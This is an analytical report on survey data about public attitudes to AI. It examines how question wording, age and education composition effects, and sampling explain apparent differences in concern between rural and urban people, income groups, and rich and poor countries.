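Separate questions about concern and excitement avoid the problem of one-sided statements, though the totals can still mislead. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. The 80% isn't directly comparable to Pew's 52%, which counts only people who are more concerned than excited.

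### Asking about oneself or the country

People expect AI to be worse for the country than for themselves. In YouGov's poll of March and April, 46% expected negative effects on society and 31% positive ones, while 28% expected negative effects on their own lives and 31% positive ones. Pew Research Center found a weaker version of this pattern in February: 40% negative and 16% positive for society, 31% and 23% for the respondent personally. The share who were unsure rose from 13% for society to 19% for their own lives, although people might be expected to know more about their own lives than about the country's next two decades.

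Fewer people expected or worried about job losses from AI when the question was narrower. In the YouGov poll, 64% of adults thought AI would reduce the total number of American jobs. Among workers, 41% thought it would reduce jobs in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut. In March, Quinnipiac asked workers only about AI making their jobs obsolete, and 30% were concerned.

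Quinnipiac's researchers suggest that people find it easier to predict a tough job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. That may be so, but expecting fewer jobs overall doesn't contradict feeling safe in your own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of the workers who felt safe. Retired people can also expect fewer jobs without having one to lose. A poor region could therefore look more worried than a rich one simply because one pollster asked about "jobs" in the poor region and another asked about "your job" in the rich one.

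### Human survival, misuse and AI agents

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI and human survival, 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026) gives the sample as 1,202 people. The margin of error is probably about 3.6 points, judging by the margin Quinnipiac published for its slightly larger March poll. An error of that size would still leave a majority concerned, but the fall from 55% to 53% between March and September in the share expecting more harm than good could easily be chance.

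The poll also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, which this report calls misuse, or autonomous AI agents doing so, which it calls loss of control. Of the respondents, 52% chose misuse, 33% chose loss of control, and 12% gave no opinion. Only 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

The share of Americans who worry about loss of control may be larger than the third who chose it in Quinnipiac's poll, because the question asked which of two worries was bigger, and someone very frightened of both still had to pick one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published 12 days before Quinnipiac's poll, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which is compatible with Quinnipiac's result. The forced choice is useful for deciding which danger to address first, but nearly useless for counting how many people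 fear each one.

Concern is also easier to express than a judgement of risk. On September 16 The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk of that outcome. The same day, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described what looks like the same poll in terms of fear. A person can rate a risk as moderate without fearing it, as many smokers do.

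Policy questions have a similar weakness. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. But 30% of the same respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Since most of the public wants slower development, the clause doesn't test whether people would support the standards despite a drawback. A harder test would mention a drawback that people would mind, such as a delayed medical treatment or a higher bill.

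### How deeply people hold these views

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American magazine. In the poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and only 6% chose AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents said extinction was likely but did not choose AI.

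That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected AI to destroy humanity and named it as a top-two issue. So roughly 7% of those who expected AI to destroy humanity made it a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and with rounding the difference could be close to zero. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Some may think their vote wouldn't change anything. Others may have agreed with an alarming statement they had never thought about before. The "top two" format also leaves out voters who care about AI but worry more about two other issues, such as rent and a parent's care.

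Fewer people cite AI as a risk when they have to think of it themselves than when a question mentions it. When researchers asked British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without suggesting any, about 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and 37% for pandemics. The 9% is not directly comparable with Quinnipiac's 73%, because the countries differ and the British respondents could list only three things. Still, most people who say they are concerned when a pollster mentions AI and human survival together probably would not have raised the subject themselves.

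Wording affects answers to numerical questions even more. Forecasting researchers reported in 2023 that when they asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, the median answer was 5%. When they then asked people from the same sample to fill in "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, the median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. People rarely type fractions of a percent into a box, and seeing a list of rare events lowers their answers, so neither number can be taken as a belief that respondents already had.

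General attitudes to AI seem more stable than that. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both its spring and summer surveys and compared each person's answers. The correlation between the two surveys was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the United States and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the spring answers did not help predict the summer ones. Americans were about as consistent in their outlook on AI as in reports of their own behaviour, though the outlook figure rests on only 1,089 people, probably because it leaves out those who were unsure in either survey. Annenberg did not ask about extinction.

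## Comparing rural and low-income people with their compatriots

Polls that split answers by where people live or what they earn are easy to misread, even with a good sample and a clear question. Rural people are older on average than city people, and people on low incomes include many pensioners and few graduates. A gap between rural and urban answers, or between income groups, may therefore be largely due to age or education.

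Writers also tend to merge separate claims about rural and poorer people: that they know less about AI, that they haven't made up their minds about it, and that they worry about it more. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where people with little schooling or money have clearly heard less about AI and are more often undecided. Rural people as such are hardly more undecided than anyone else. Whether any of these groups worries more depends heavily on the question asked.

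### Separating place from age

Suppose that 40% of younger people and 60% of older people worry about AI, in both the city and the countryside. If older people make up 30% of adults in the city and 60% in the countryside, then 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46% of city adults worry, compared with 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52% of rural adults. A newspaper could accurately report that rural people are more worried, but the whole six-point gap is a composition effect, because rural and city people of the same age are equally likely to worry.

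With two age groups, the effect is the difference between the places in their share of older people, multiplied by the difference in worry between old and young, which here is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. The formula helps in checking published figures because it shows roughly how large a gap age or schooling could produce.

A researcher can remove the effect of age by comparing villagers with city people of the same age, or by weighting the rural sample to the city's age mix, which would bring the countryside down to 46%. Regression does much the same for several traits at once. If worry in the countryside were five points higher at every age, the raw figures would be 57% and 46%, and the adjustment would attribute six points of the gap to age and five to place. Composition can also hide an effect of place. If villagers were six points less worried than city people at every age, both places would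 come out at 46%.

The right figure depends on the question. A mayor who wants to know how many villagers are worried needs the raw 52%, while a researcher who wants to know whether rural life itself makes people worry needs the adjusted figure. Even the adjusted figure accounts only for traits that the survey recorded, and choosing which of them to hold constant is harder than calculating the adjusted figure. For example, if young people in a village stop studying early because there is no college nearby, adjusting for education removes part of the effect of living there.

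### Use of AI by place

Places differ more clearly in how much people use AI than in what they think of it. In *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated for Microsoft the share of working-age people in every American county who actively use AI tools. Their estimates were 32.9% for metropolitan counties, 21.8% for counties with smaller towns and 16.2% for rural counties. The gap also appears within states such as Minnesota, where the same data give 28.4% for metropolitan counties and 13.1% for rural ones, according to Axios (2026).

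Much of the rural figure comes from a model rather than from direct counts. The researchers used anonymised records of Microsoft users, mostly on desktop and laptop computers, to measure how many used services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot. Small counties have too few users for a reliable figure, so the model combined each county's own data with information about its neighbours, its state, its age mix and how urban it is. The estimate for Harding County, New Mexico (635 residents), rests almost entirely on this additional information. The model learned what is typical of rural counties from data, so the researchers did not simply assume the gap. But a tiny county where people had adopted AI unusually fast would probably still get an ordinary rural figure.

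Misra and colleagues tested the model by removing one state at a time and predicting values for its counties from the rest of the country. These predictions correlated at 0.88 with the full model's estimates. The researchers ran this test only on the 1,602 counties with more than 10,000 regular users, which left out the least populated places.

A survey with quite different weaknesses gives a similar picture. The Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), run by several universities, surveyed nearly 21,000 people across all 50 states online between April 10 and June 5, 2025. Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI* reports that half had used at least one major AI tool, and that rural, older and lower-income people were less likely to have done so. West Virginia was the only state below 40%, at 33%, and is also last in Microsoft's ranking, at 20.8%.

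Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, says that a big gap in AI use between metropolitan and rural counties remains after controlling for things like age and income (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *America's new AI map shows something surprising*). The technical paper does not include that estimate, but a rough check with the composition formula supports him on age. The 2024 Nebraska Rural Poll, a postal survey by the University of Nebraska, found that 55% of rural Nebraskans under 30 had used an AI tool, against 17% of those aged 50 to 64. For a 38-point difference like that to produce Microsoft's 16.7-point gap, the share of young adults in metropolitan and rural counties would have to differ by about 44 percentage points, and the actual difference is far smaller.

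Education alone explains no more of the gap than age does. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a poll of 1,090 Americans in November 2025, 78% of people with a bachelor's degree used AI in their personal lives at least occasionally, compared with 60% of those with some college and 50% of those with no more than a high school education. If the share of graduates were 15 points lower in rural counties, that would lower use there by only three or four points. These estimates are rough because the sources measure use in different ways, but age and education together seem to leave much of the gap unexplained.

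Jobs probably account for some of the rest. Misra and colleagues found lower use in counties with more farming, mining, construction and manufacturing, and higher use in counties with more finance, health care and professional services, even after adjusting for age, income and how urban the county is. Roofers, for example, have little use for a chatbot at work wherever they live. Use is also much higher where there are many students. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026) gives average use of 28.6% in counties with many residents aged 18 to 24 and 20.3% elsewhere. Use reaches 64.2% in Story County, home of Iowa State University, though people rarely associate Iowa with technology.

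"Rural" also means different things in different sources. Microsoft's rural counties have at most about 5,000 people living in towns. The Nebraska Rural Poll covers 86 counties, including the area around the city of Grand Island, which the government has classed as metropolitan since 2013. The poll found that 27% of people had used an AI tool by mid-2024, while Microsoft's figure for 2026 is 16.2%. The first figure counts everyone who had ever tried an AI tool and the second counts active users in more remote counties, so the difference doesn't show that rural Americans are giving up on AI.

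### How much people have heard

The best recent evidence on awareness of AI in a largely rural state is a university survey of 1,750 Nebraskans, reported in *Nebraska Annual Social Survey Snapshot* (Ganshert and Olson, 2026). The survey used a random sample of addresses, collected answers by post and online between February and May 2026, and had a response rate of 22%. Statewide, 47% had heard or read a lot about AI. Gayman (2026) points out in *Nebraska Snapshot shows AI awareness differs by age, education, income* that Pew found the same share nationally, so Nebraskans as a whole are not unusual in this respect.

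The differences within the state are large. Among people with a bachelor's degree, 65% had heard a lot, compared with 26% of those with a high school education or less. The figure was 61% for people earning $100,000 or more and 38% for those earning under $50,000. The gap by residence was smaller, with 49% in towns or cities and 38% on farms or in open country. That comparison does not quite separate rural from urban people, because villages of 300 people are grouped with Omaha.

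The 11-point gap by residence may well reflect differences in age and education. In this survey, 64% of people under 45 had heard a lot, compared with 20% of those 65 and over, a 44-point difference. If the farm and open-country group had a 12-point larger share of people over 65 and a 12-point smaller share under 45, age alone would lower its awareness by about five points. A 14-point shift from graduates to people with no more than high school would lower it by about five more. The joint effect would be smaller than the sum because older people tend to have fewer degrees. Still, modest differences in the group's makeup could account for most of the gap, which is not true of Microsoft's gap in use.

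Age probably also explains some of the apparent effect of low income, since only 19% of retired people had heard a lot and many of them have low incomes. Awareness does not rise steadily with income either. People earning between $50,000 and $100,000 were no better informed than those earning less (39% against 38%).

### Having no settled view

CHIP50 asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, and let people say they were not sure. The table gives the results by group, as Stanford HAI published them. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out unsure respondents.

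| Group | Too far | Not far enough | Not sure | Not far enough, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 27% | 41% | 33% | 60% |
| Urban | 29% | 38% | 33% | 57% |
| Suburban | 25% | 42% | 32% | 63% |
| Rural | 25% | 39% | 36% | 61% |
| Income under $30,000 | 29% | 35% | 37% | 55% |
| Income $100,000 or more | 29% | 44% | 26% | 60% |
| High school or less | 27% | 34% | 38% | 56% |
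| College degree | 26% | 46% | 28% | 64% |
| Aged 18–29 | 35% | 38% | 27% | 52% |
| Aged 65 and over | 16% | 51% | 33% | 76% |

Rural people were only three points more likely than urban people to be unsure. The gap was 11 points between the lowest and highest income groups and 10 points between the least and most educated. So being undecided is linked to income and schooling far more than to living in the countryside.

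People on low incomes are less likely than the well-off to say that regulation will fall short (35% against 44%), but much of that nine-point gap arises because they more often answer "not sure". Among those who gave a view, the gap is between five and six points. Respondents were predicting what the federal government will do, so someone could answer "not sure" and still be certain that AI is dangerous.

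Rural and urban people were about equally likely to say that regulation will not go far enough (39% and 38%), but this similarity may also hide larger differences that cancel out. Rural Americans are older and more often white than urban Americans, and both traits are associated with giving this answer. Among white respondents, 44% gave it, compared with 36% of Hispanic and 32% of Black respondents. Rural Americans are also less likely to have a degree, and people without degrees give this answer less often. Without a breakdown by several traits at once, it is impossible to say whether where people live has an effect of its own.

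State figures are even less useful for measuring the effect of living near a technology hub. Missouri and Washington had the highest shares of respondents expecting too little regulation, at 48%, while New York and Tennessee had the highest shares expecting too much, at 31%. Washington is home to Microsoft and Amazon, and Missouri has no comparable technology company. If CHIP50 spread its respondents evenly, each state had about 420, and the margin of error for one state is close to five points. With samples that small, the state that ranks first out of 50 usually does so partly by chance.

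The Nebraska Rural Poll shows that people can know little about AI and still appear to have strong opinions about it. In 2024, 53% of respondents said they were not at all or only slightly informed about AI. Yet 51% were "not at all" confident that AI serves the public's best interest, and another 31% were only slightly confident. The published answers to that question include no "don't know", so someone with no opinion may well have ticked "not at all". The poll did report "don't know" answers to questions about how AI would affect jobs, health care and other things over ten years, and about a fifth of respondents chose that answer each time.

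### Worry about AI

NORC's November 2025 figures do not show pessimism about AI falling as education rises, so they do not support the idea that less informed people are more worried. Among people with a high school education or less, 52% expected AI to make American society worse over 20 years, as did 59% of people with some college and 54% of college graduates. With about 1,090 respondents split three ways, the two-point difference between the least and most educated groups could easily be due to chance.

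Graduates were slightly more likely than the least educated group to expect society to get worse, which is surprising because they were more likely to use AI and users were less pessimistic. Among people who never used AI in their personal lives, 65% expected society to get worse, compared with an average of about 48% across daily, weekly and occasional users. Half of the least educated group never used AI, compared with 22% of graduates. If pessimism depended only on whether people used AI, about 57% of the least educated group and 52% of graduates would have been pessimistic. Graduates may therefore be more pessimistic than less educated people with similar AI use, although the sample is too small to be sure.

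Trust follows a different pattern, rising with education and income. NORC also asked whether people trusted the information that AI provides, and 61% of graduates had at least some trust in it, compared with 41% of people with no more than a high school education. The share ranged from 35% among people earning under $30,000 to 58% among those earning $100,000 or more. People can doubt a chatbot's answers without thinking it dangerous, so a headline such as "poorer Americans distrust AI" would be accurate but would not mean that poorer Americans are more afraid of AI.

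Rural people also seem to trust AI less than city people do. Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) reports that most city respondents expected AI to serve the public interest, while fewer than four in ten rural respondents did. Axios gives this as one reason rural people use AI less. But their lower trust could equally result from using AI less, or both could come from differences in age and schooling.

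People in farming and industrial regions are less likely than people near the hubs to expect AI to affect their jobs. Price (2025), in *New Report*, reproduces the main findings of CHIP50. Majorities in every state expected AI to affect their jobs within five years, with the highest shares in places such as California, Massachusetts, New York, Texas and Georgia, and lower ones from Iowa to West Virginia. These findings don't measure worry, because people may welcome an effect on their jobs. The lower shares in the Corn Belt and Rust Belt may also reflect an accurate expectation rather than complacency, if farm and factory work changes later than office work. The figures are averages for whole states, so they don't show how expectations differed between, for example, farm labourers and insurance clerks in the same state.

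The Nebraska Rural Poll comes closer to measuring worry. In 2024, 62% of rural Nebraskans expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next ten years, and 64% expected a negative impact on job opportunities. The 62% is not directly comparable with Pew's 40% for the country as a whole, because Pew offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer and the Nebraska poll did not. The Nebraska poll also surveyed no city residents for comparison. Only 17% of the households it approached replied, and the university weighted their answers by age alone.

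The poll is more useful for comparing groups of rural people, since everyone answered the same questions in the same way. These comparisons show differences that an average for all rural people would hide. Of people working in agriculture, 27% expected AI to improve their own well-being, compared with 5% of those in food service and personal care. But 56% of both groups expected AI to be good for agriculture, so the service workers were not simply hostile to the technology. Views also varied with community size. About a quarter of people in or near places with at least 5,000 residents thought AI would help the US economy, compared with just over one in ten in or near places with 500 or fewer.

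Two other results make it harder to generalize about worry. In the 2026 Nebraska survey, 50% of people on farms or in open country felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, compared with 44% in towns and cities. Ganshert and Olson found no statistically significant difference by residence, income or education on this question, but age mattered a lot: 62% of people 65 and over felt this way, compared with 35% of those under 45. Rural concern is clearer about data centres, as DRGNews' *Survey Finds Rural Americans Most Concerned About AI Data Centers* (2026) reports. A Pew analysis by Radde (2026) gives an obvious possible reason in its title, *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*.

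### Poorer people outside the United States

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports two main findings from the 2021 World Risk Poll. Neither shows that poorer people within a country are more worried about AI, though the title seems to suggest this is true worldwide. The first finding compares countries, and about 35% of people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries thought AI would mostly harm people in their country. The second compares people by personal income, but it is about data theft. Among internet users, 56% of those finding it "very difficult" to live on their income were very worried that someone would steal their personal information, against 35% of those living comfortably.

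Even the 21-point gap on data theft may be partly a composition effect, this time caused by differences between countries rather than age groups. Suppose two countries have equal populations. In the first, 10% of people struggle financially, and 30% of rich and poor alike are worried. In the second, half struggle, and 60% of rich and poor alike are worried. In the combined population, 55% of the people who struggle are worried, compared with 41% of everyone else, although money makes no difference within either country. In the foundation's national examples, 82% of struggling people in Malaysia were worried about data theft, compared with 5% in Lithuania. Measuring the effect of income would also require the figures for financially comfortable people in each country.

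For religion, the foundation does provide a within-country comparison. Worldwide, 32% of people who called religion important in their daily lives expected AI to mostly help their country, compared with 48% of other people. Within the United States the figures were 25% and 43%, so the gap does not arise only because religious people live in different countries from everyone else. Religious Americans are older on average, however, so age could explain some of the American gap.

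Pew's 25-country survey found that less educated people are especially likely to be "more concerned than excited" about AI. This is better evidence on social position outside the United States, though it is not what NORC's American figures on society would lead us to expect. Pew and NORC asked different questions, and people who have hardly used AI may be less likely to describe themselves as "excited". In countries where secondary schooling spread only recently, less educated people also tend to be older, so differences between education groups may partly reflect age.

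Comparisons of rural and urban opinion about AI seem to be scarce outside the United States. Online international surveys can't provide them because they reach few villagers in poorer countries. Lavista Ferres, who grew up in rural Uruguay, told Fortune that a technological divide between town and country is the norm in many countries. That is plausible for AI use, but American figures give little reason to assume that a gap in use means a similar gap in worry.

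## Comparing rich and poor countries

Pollsters have reached opposite conclusions about whether people in poor countries fear AI more than people in rich ones. For the 2021 World Risk Poll, Gallup interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries, and Lloyd's Register Foundation reported the most worry in some of the poorest regions. In Eastern Africa, 51% expected AI to mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years, and 22% expected it to mostly help. Later surveys suggest that people in poorer countries are more hopeful. These include the United Nations Development Programme's 2025 survey of 21 countries, the 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, and Ipsos polling that found more excitement in Asia and Latin America than in Europe and North America.

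Much of the conflict between the surveys comes from Gallup's 2021 poll, whose results for Africa and Europe also differ sharply from Gallup's 2019 results. The later surveys add to the conflict because they leave out almost all of Eastern Africa. The remaining conflict is hard to resolve because Gallup does not seem to have asked the question since 2021.

### The World Risk Poll in 2019 and 2021

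Gallup first asked about AI in 2019, when it interviewed 154,195 people in 142 countries. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) found the most worry in Latin America, North America and Europe, while Africans leaned towards hope. The table compares its regional figures with those the foundation published for 2021. The foundation split Africa into four regions and Europe into three, so the table gives the lowest and highest regional figures for each continent.

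| Region | Mostly harm, 2019 | Mostly help, 2019 | Mostly harm, 2021 | Mostly help, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 49% | 26% | 34% | 30% |
| North America | 47% | 41% | 34% | 33% |
| Europe | 43% | 38% | 27–35% | 38–48% |
| Central Asia | 34% | 36% | 28% | 33% |
| Middle East | 33% | 38% | 32% | 32% |
| South Asia | 33% | 31% | 36% | 31% |
| Africa | 31% | 41% | 33–51% | 22–30% |
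| Southeast Asia | 25% | 37% | 27% | 33% |
| East Asia | 11% | 59% | 13% | 57% |

Among countries in both polls, the overall shares hardly changed. The share expecting AI to help went from 40% to 39%, and the share expecting harm went from 30% to 28%. But Africa and Europe reversed positions. In 2021, more people expected harm than help in all four African regions, and the opposite was true in all three European regions. It is hard to believe that Africans and Europeans changed their minds in opposite directions within two years, before ChatGPT existed.

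Some of the shift between 2019 and 2021 comes from a change in how many people took no side. In North America, their share rose from 12% to about a third, so the hopeful and worried shares both fell. Among North Americans who did take a side, the share expecting harm barely changed, from 53% to 51%. In Africa, the shift remains among people who took a side. In 2019, 43% of them expected harm, compared with between 55% and 70% in the four African regions in 2021.

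Undecided people also distort comparisons between regions. In 2019, 47% of North Americans and 33% of South Asians expected harm, which makes South Asians look much less worried. But 36% of South Asians took no side, and among those who did, 52% expected harm, almost the same share as in North America.

The question also changed. In 2019 Gallup asked about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" in a list that also included genetically modified food and nuclear power. In 2021 AI had its own question, which added that the machines decide "on their own". Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) places it right after a question about driverless cars, in which 65% of people said they would not feel safe in one. Imagining a ride in a driverless car may lead people to judge AI more harshly, which could help explain the African shift but not the European one.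 Europeans may have judged AI more harshly in 2019 because the list included genetically modified food and nuclear power, which many of them dislike. This is speculation, and testing it would take an experiment with both versions of the question.

Gallup's switch to telephone interviews during the pandemic cannot explain much of the change in sub-Saharan Africa, where it still interviewed mostly in person. The number of countries surveyed also fell from 142 to 121. Regional averages give more weight to populous countries, so they can change a lot when one large country drops out.

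Both sets of results have led to overstatements. Lloyd's Register Foundation wrote in a press release, *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*, that "clear majorities" in five low-income regions expected AI to mostly harm people. Its own report shows a majority only in Eastern Africa. In the other four regions the figure was between 33% and 37%, and in Southern Asia the worried outnumbered the hopeful by only five percentage points. Neudert and colleagues presented the 2019 answers as views on AI in decision making, and concluded that many governments would struggle to win support for AI in public services. Gallup's question did not mention governments, so a respondent who expected harm from factory robots would have been counted as sceptical of automated decisions on welfare claims.

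A third set of answers to the same question would help show which year was unusual. Gallup ran the World Risk Poll again in 2023 and 2025, but the foundation's published question lists for those years include nothing about AI. A note beside the 2019 question implies that Gallup repeated it in 2023, but the question is not on the 2023 list, so the note is probably a mistake. Researchers can check this in the foundation's free data. For now, the latest worldwide answers to this question are from 2021.

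### Pew's 25 countries

The best evidence since then comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 25 countries in the first half of 2025. The table lists its results by country, ordered by the share of people who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The last column gives the share with at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively. The income groups are the World Bank's.

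| Country | Income group | Heard a lot about AI | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Trust own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | 47% | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% |
| Italy | High | 45% | 50% | 37% | 12% | 37% |
| Australia | High | 44% | 49% | 38% | 13% | 65% |
| Brazil | Middle | 22% | 48% | 37% | 10% | 36% |
| Greece | High | 34% | 47% | 39% | 10% | 22% |
| Canada | High | 41% | 45% | 45% | 9% | 64% |
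| United Kingdom | High | 41% | 39% | 46% | 13% | 57% |
| Argentina | Middle | 24% | 39% | 41% | 13% | 33% |
| Spain | High | 30% | 39% | 38% | 19% | 55% |
| Poland | High | 34% | 37% | 42% | 15% | 53% |
| Mexico | Middle | 19% | 35% | 47% | 13% | 50% |
| France | High | 52% | 35% | 49% | 15% | 47% |
| Netherlands | High | 46% | 34% | 48% | 16% | 68% |
| Hungary | High | 38% | 33% | 47% | 18% | 56% |
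| Indonesia | Middle | 18% | 32% | 49% | 14% | 74% |
| Kenya | Middle | 12% | 31% | 43% | 17% | 54% |
| Sweden | High | 46% | 31% | 45% | 22% | 55% |
| South Africa | Middle | 30% | 30% | 42% | 18% | 64% |
| Germany | High | 51% | 29% | 53% | 17% | 70% |
| Japan | High | 53% | 28% | 55% | 16% | 41% |
| Turkey | Middle | 19% | 26% | 35% | 19% | 60% |
| Nigeria | Middle | 17% | 24% | 36% | 20% | 46% |
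| Israel | High | 36% | 21% | 34% | 29% | 72% |
| India | Middle | 14% | 19% | 39% | 16% | 89% |
| South Korea | High | 21% | 16% | 61% | 22% | 55% |

These figures give little support to the idea that people in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI. The median share of people who were more concerned than excited was 31% in the middle-income countries and 36% in the high-income ones. The median share who were more excited than concerned was about 16% in both groups. Excited people outnumbered concerned people only in Israel and South Korea, which are both rich.

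Even the five-point difference in concern may partly reflect age. In most of the 25 countries, adults over 50 were more concerned than those under 35, and rich countries have older populations. If older people are 20 points more concerned than younger ones, a country where older people's share of adults is 25 points larger will be five points more concerned overall. This age gap was 41 points in Greece and seven in the United States. Pew found no significant gap in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea or Turkey, so age may matter less where AI is newer to most people.

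Income makes a much clearer difference to awareness. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between income per head and the share who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81. In Kenya 49% of adults had heard nothing at all, as had 43% in Indonesia and 35% in India. Yet 91% of Kenyans answered the question about concern and excitement, so at least 40% of all Kenyan adults gave a view on something they had never heard of, and could only have been reacting to the interviewer's words. Many Indians who had heard nothing gave no answer, and about a quarter of the Indian sample chose none of the three options.

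Countries with greater awareness of AI tend to be slightly more concerned about it, but the correlation, calculated from the table, is only about 0.4. Within many countries, by contrast, people who have heard a lot about AI are more often excited about it than those who have heard less. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. The differences between countries therefore do not show that learning about AI makes a person worry.

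### Which countries and people later surveys reached

The surveys that found hope in poorer countries covered very few African ones. Ipsos' yearly survey included one African country, South Africa, in 2025. The University of Melbourne and KPMG covered Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and Public First covered Nigeria and South Africa. None included a country in Eastern Africa, where worry was highest in 2021, or any country the World Bank classes as low-income. The poorer countries in these surveys were mostly middle-income countries in Asia and Latin America.

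Kenya, the only Eastern African country in Pew's survey, allows a rough comparison over time. In 2021, 57% of Kenyans expected AI to mostly harm people and no more than 25% expected it to mostly help. In 2025, 31% were more concerned than excited and 17% were more excited than concerned. The fall from 57% to 31% does not show that Kenyans became less worried, because the 2025 question offered "equally both" as an answer, which many who would have chosen a side in 2021 could have chosen instead. On both questions, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by roughly two to one.

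Americans seem to have changed more. In 2021, 34% expected harm and 32% expected help on Gallup's question. By 2025, Pew found five times as many mainly concerned as mainly excited. Pew's wording exaggerates the contrast, but American concern also rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023 on a Pew question whose wording stayed the same. Poor countries may now look hopeful partly because the United States, the country writers most often compare them with, has become more worried. Not all rich countries became more worried. According to Stanford HAI, the share of people telling Ipsos that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France between 2022 and 2025.

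The online surveys also missed most of the people whom Gallup interviewed in the poorest regions, and the 2021 poll allows a rough estimate of how much this affects the results. Worldwide, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help and 26% expected harm. Among people without access, 28% expected help and 32% expected harm. In Eastern Africa, 29% of people had been online in the previous month. If the gap there was the same as worldwide, about 33% of Eastern Africans with internet access expected help and 47% expected harm. An online poll would then have made the region look more hopeful than it was, but would still have found that more people expected harm than help.

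The Melbourne and KPMG researchers found that employees in countries such as India, China and Nigeria had high workplace use of AI and similarly high trust in it. In most of North America and Europe, about half of employees used AI regularly and between 40% and 48% trusted it. Among whole populations, however, Stanford HAI reports that AI use rises strongly with income per head. The Melbourne and KPMG survey suggests that office workers in Lagos are keener on AI than office workers in Berlin, but it covers only employees, so it provides almost no evidence about Nigerians in general.

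Age may also affect online results. Ipsos (2026) found that, on average across 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely to be both nervous (52%) and excited (56%) about AI. Online samples from middle-income countries tend to be young, so they may give high figures for both feelings. Quoting only one of these figures would then give a one-sided picture of the country's attitudes.

According to GZERO Media, just over a third of the more than 18,000 respondents to Public First's June 2026 survey ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That figure combines eight advanced economies with seven emerging ones, so it does not show which group worries more.

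### Robots, products and jobs

The questions in these surveys also make people think of different things. Gallup asked about machines or robots that think and decide on their own, and about the country's next 20 years. Ipsos asks whether "products and services using artificial intelligence" make people excited or nervous, which is more likely to make them think of a phone app. A Ugandan farmer answering Gallup in 2021 and an Indonesian student answering Ipsos in 2025 could therefore give opposite answers even if they had the same views on AI.

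Pew and Ipsos both surveyed Indonesia in early 2025 and got different results. In the Ipsos survey, Indonesia and China had the highest levels of excitement about AI, and fewer than half of Indonesian respondents were nervous about it. In Pew's survey, 14% of Indonesians were more excited than concerned, and 32% were more concerned than excited. Ipsos asked about the two feelings separately and, like most international pollsters, works mainly online. Pew asked people to weigh one feeling against the other and interviewed them at home, and 43% of its Indonesian respondents had never heard of AI. The difference could come from the wording, the sample or both, but it is unlikely to come from a change in opinion, because the surveys were only a few weeks apart.

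The ranking of countries also depends on which use of AI a survey asks about. When Gallup asked about driverless cars in 2021, the countries where people most often said they would feel safe in one included Denmark (45%), the United Arab Emirates (44%), Afghanistan (44%), Kyrgyzstan (41%) and Nepal (38%). This group includes both rich and poor countries, although Danes were far more hopeful than most about AI in general. No country had a majority who said they would feel safe.

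Countries differ more sharply on jobs. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% in the United States and 68% in Canada expected it to eliminate jobs. Japan and South Korea are as rich as much of Europe, so the split does not follow national income either.

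### Growth, technology, religion and trust

One popular explanation is that people who expect their lives to improve also expect new technology to be good for them. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that excitement about AI seems tied to economic outlook. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, people in countries with fast-growing economies more often felt safer than they had five years earlier, while income per head made no difference (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2020). In China, 66% felt safer and only 9% expected AI to do harm. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 52% felt less safe, and people there worried more about AI than people in any other region.

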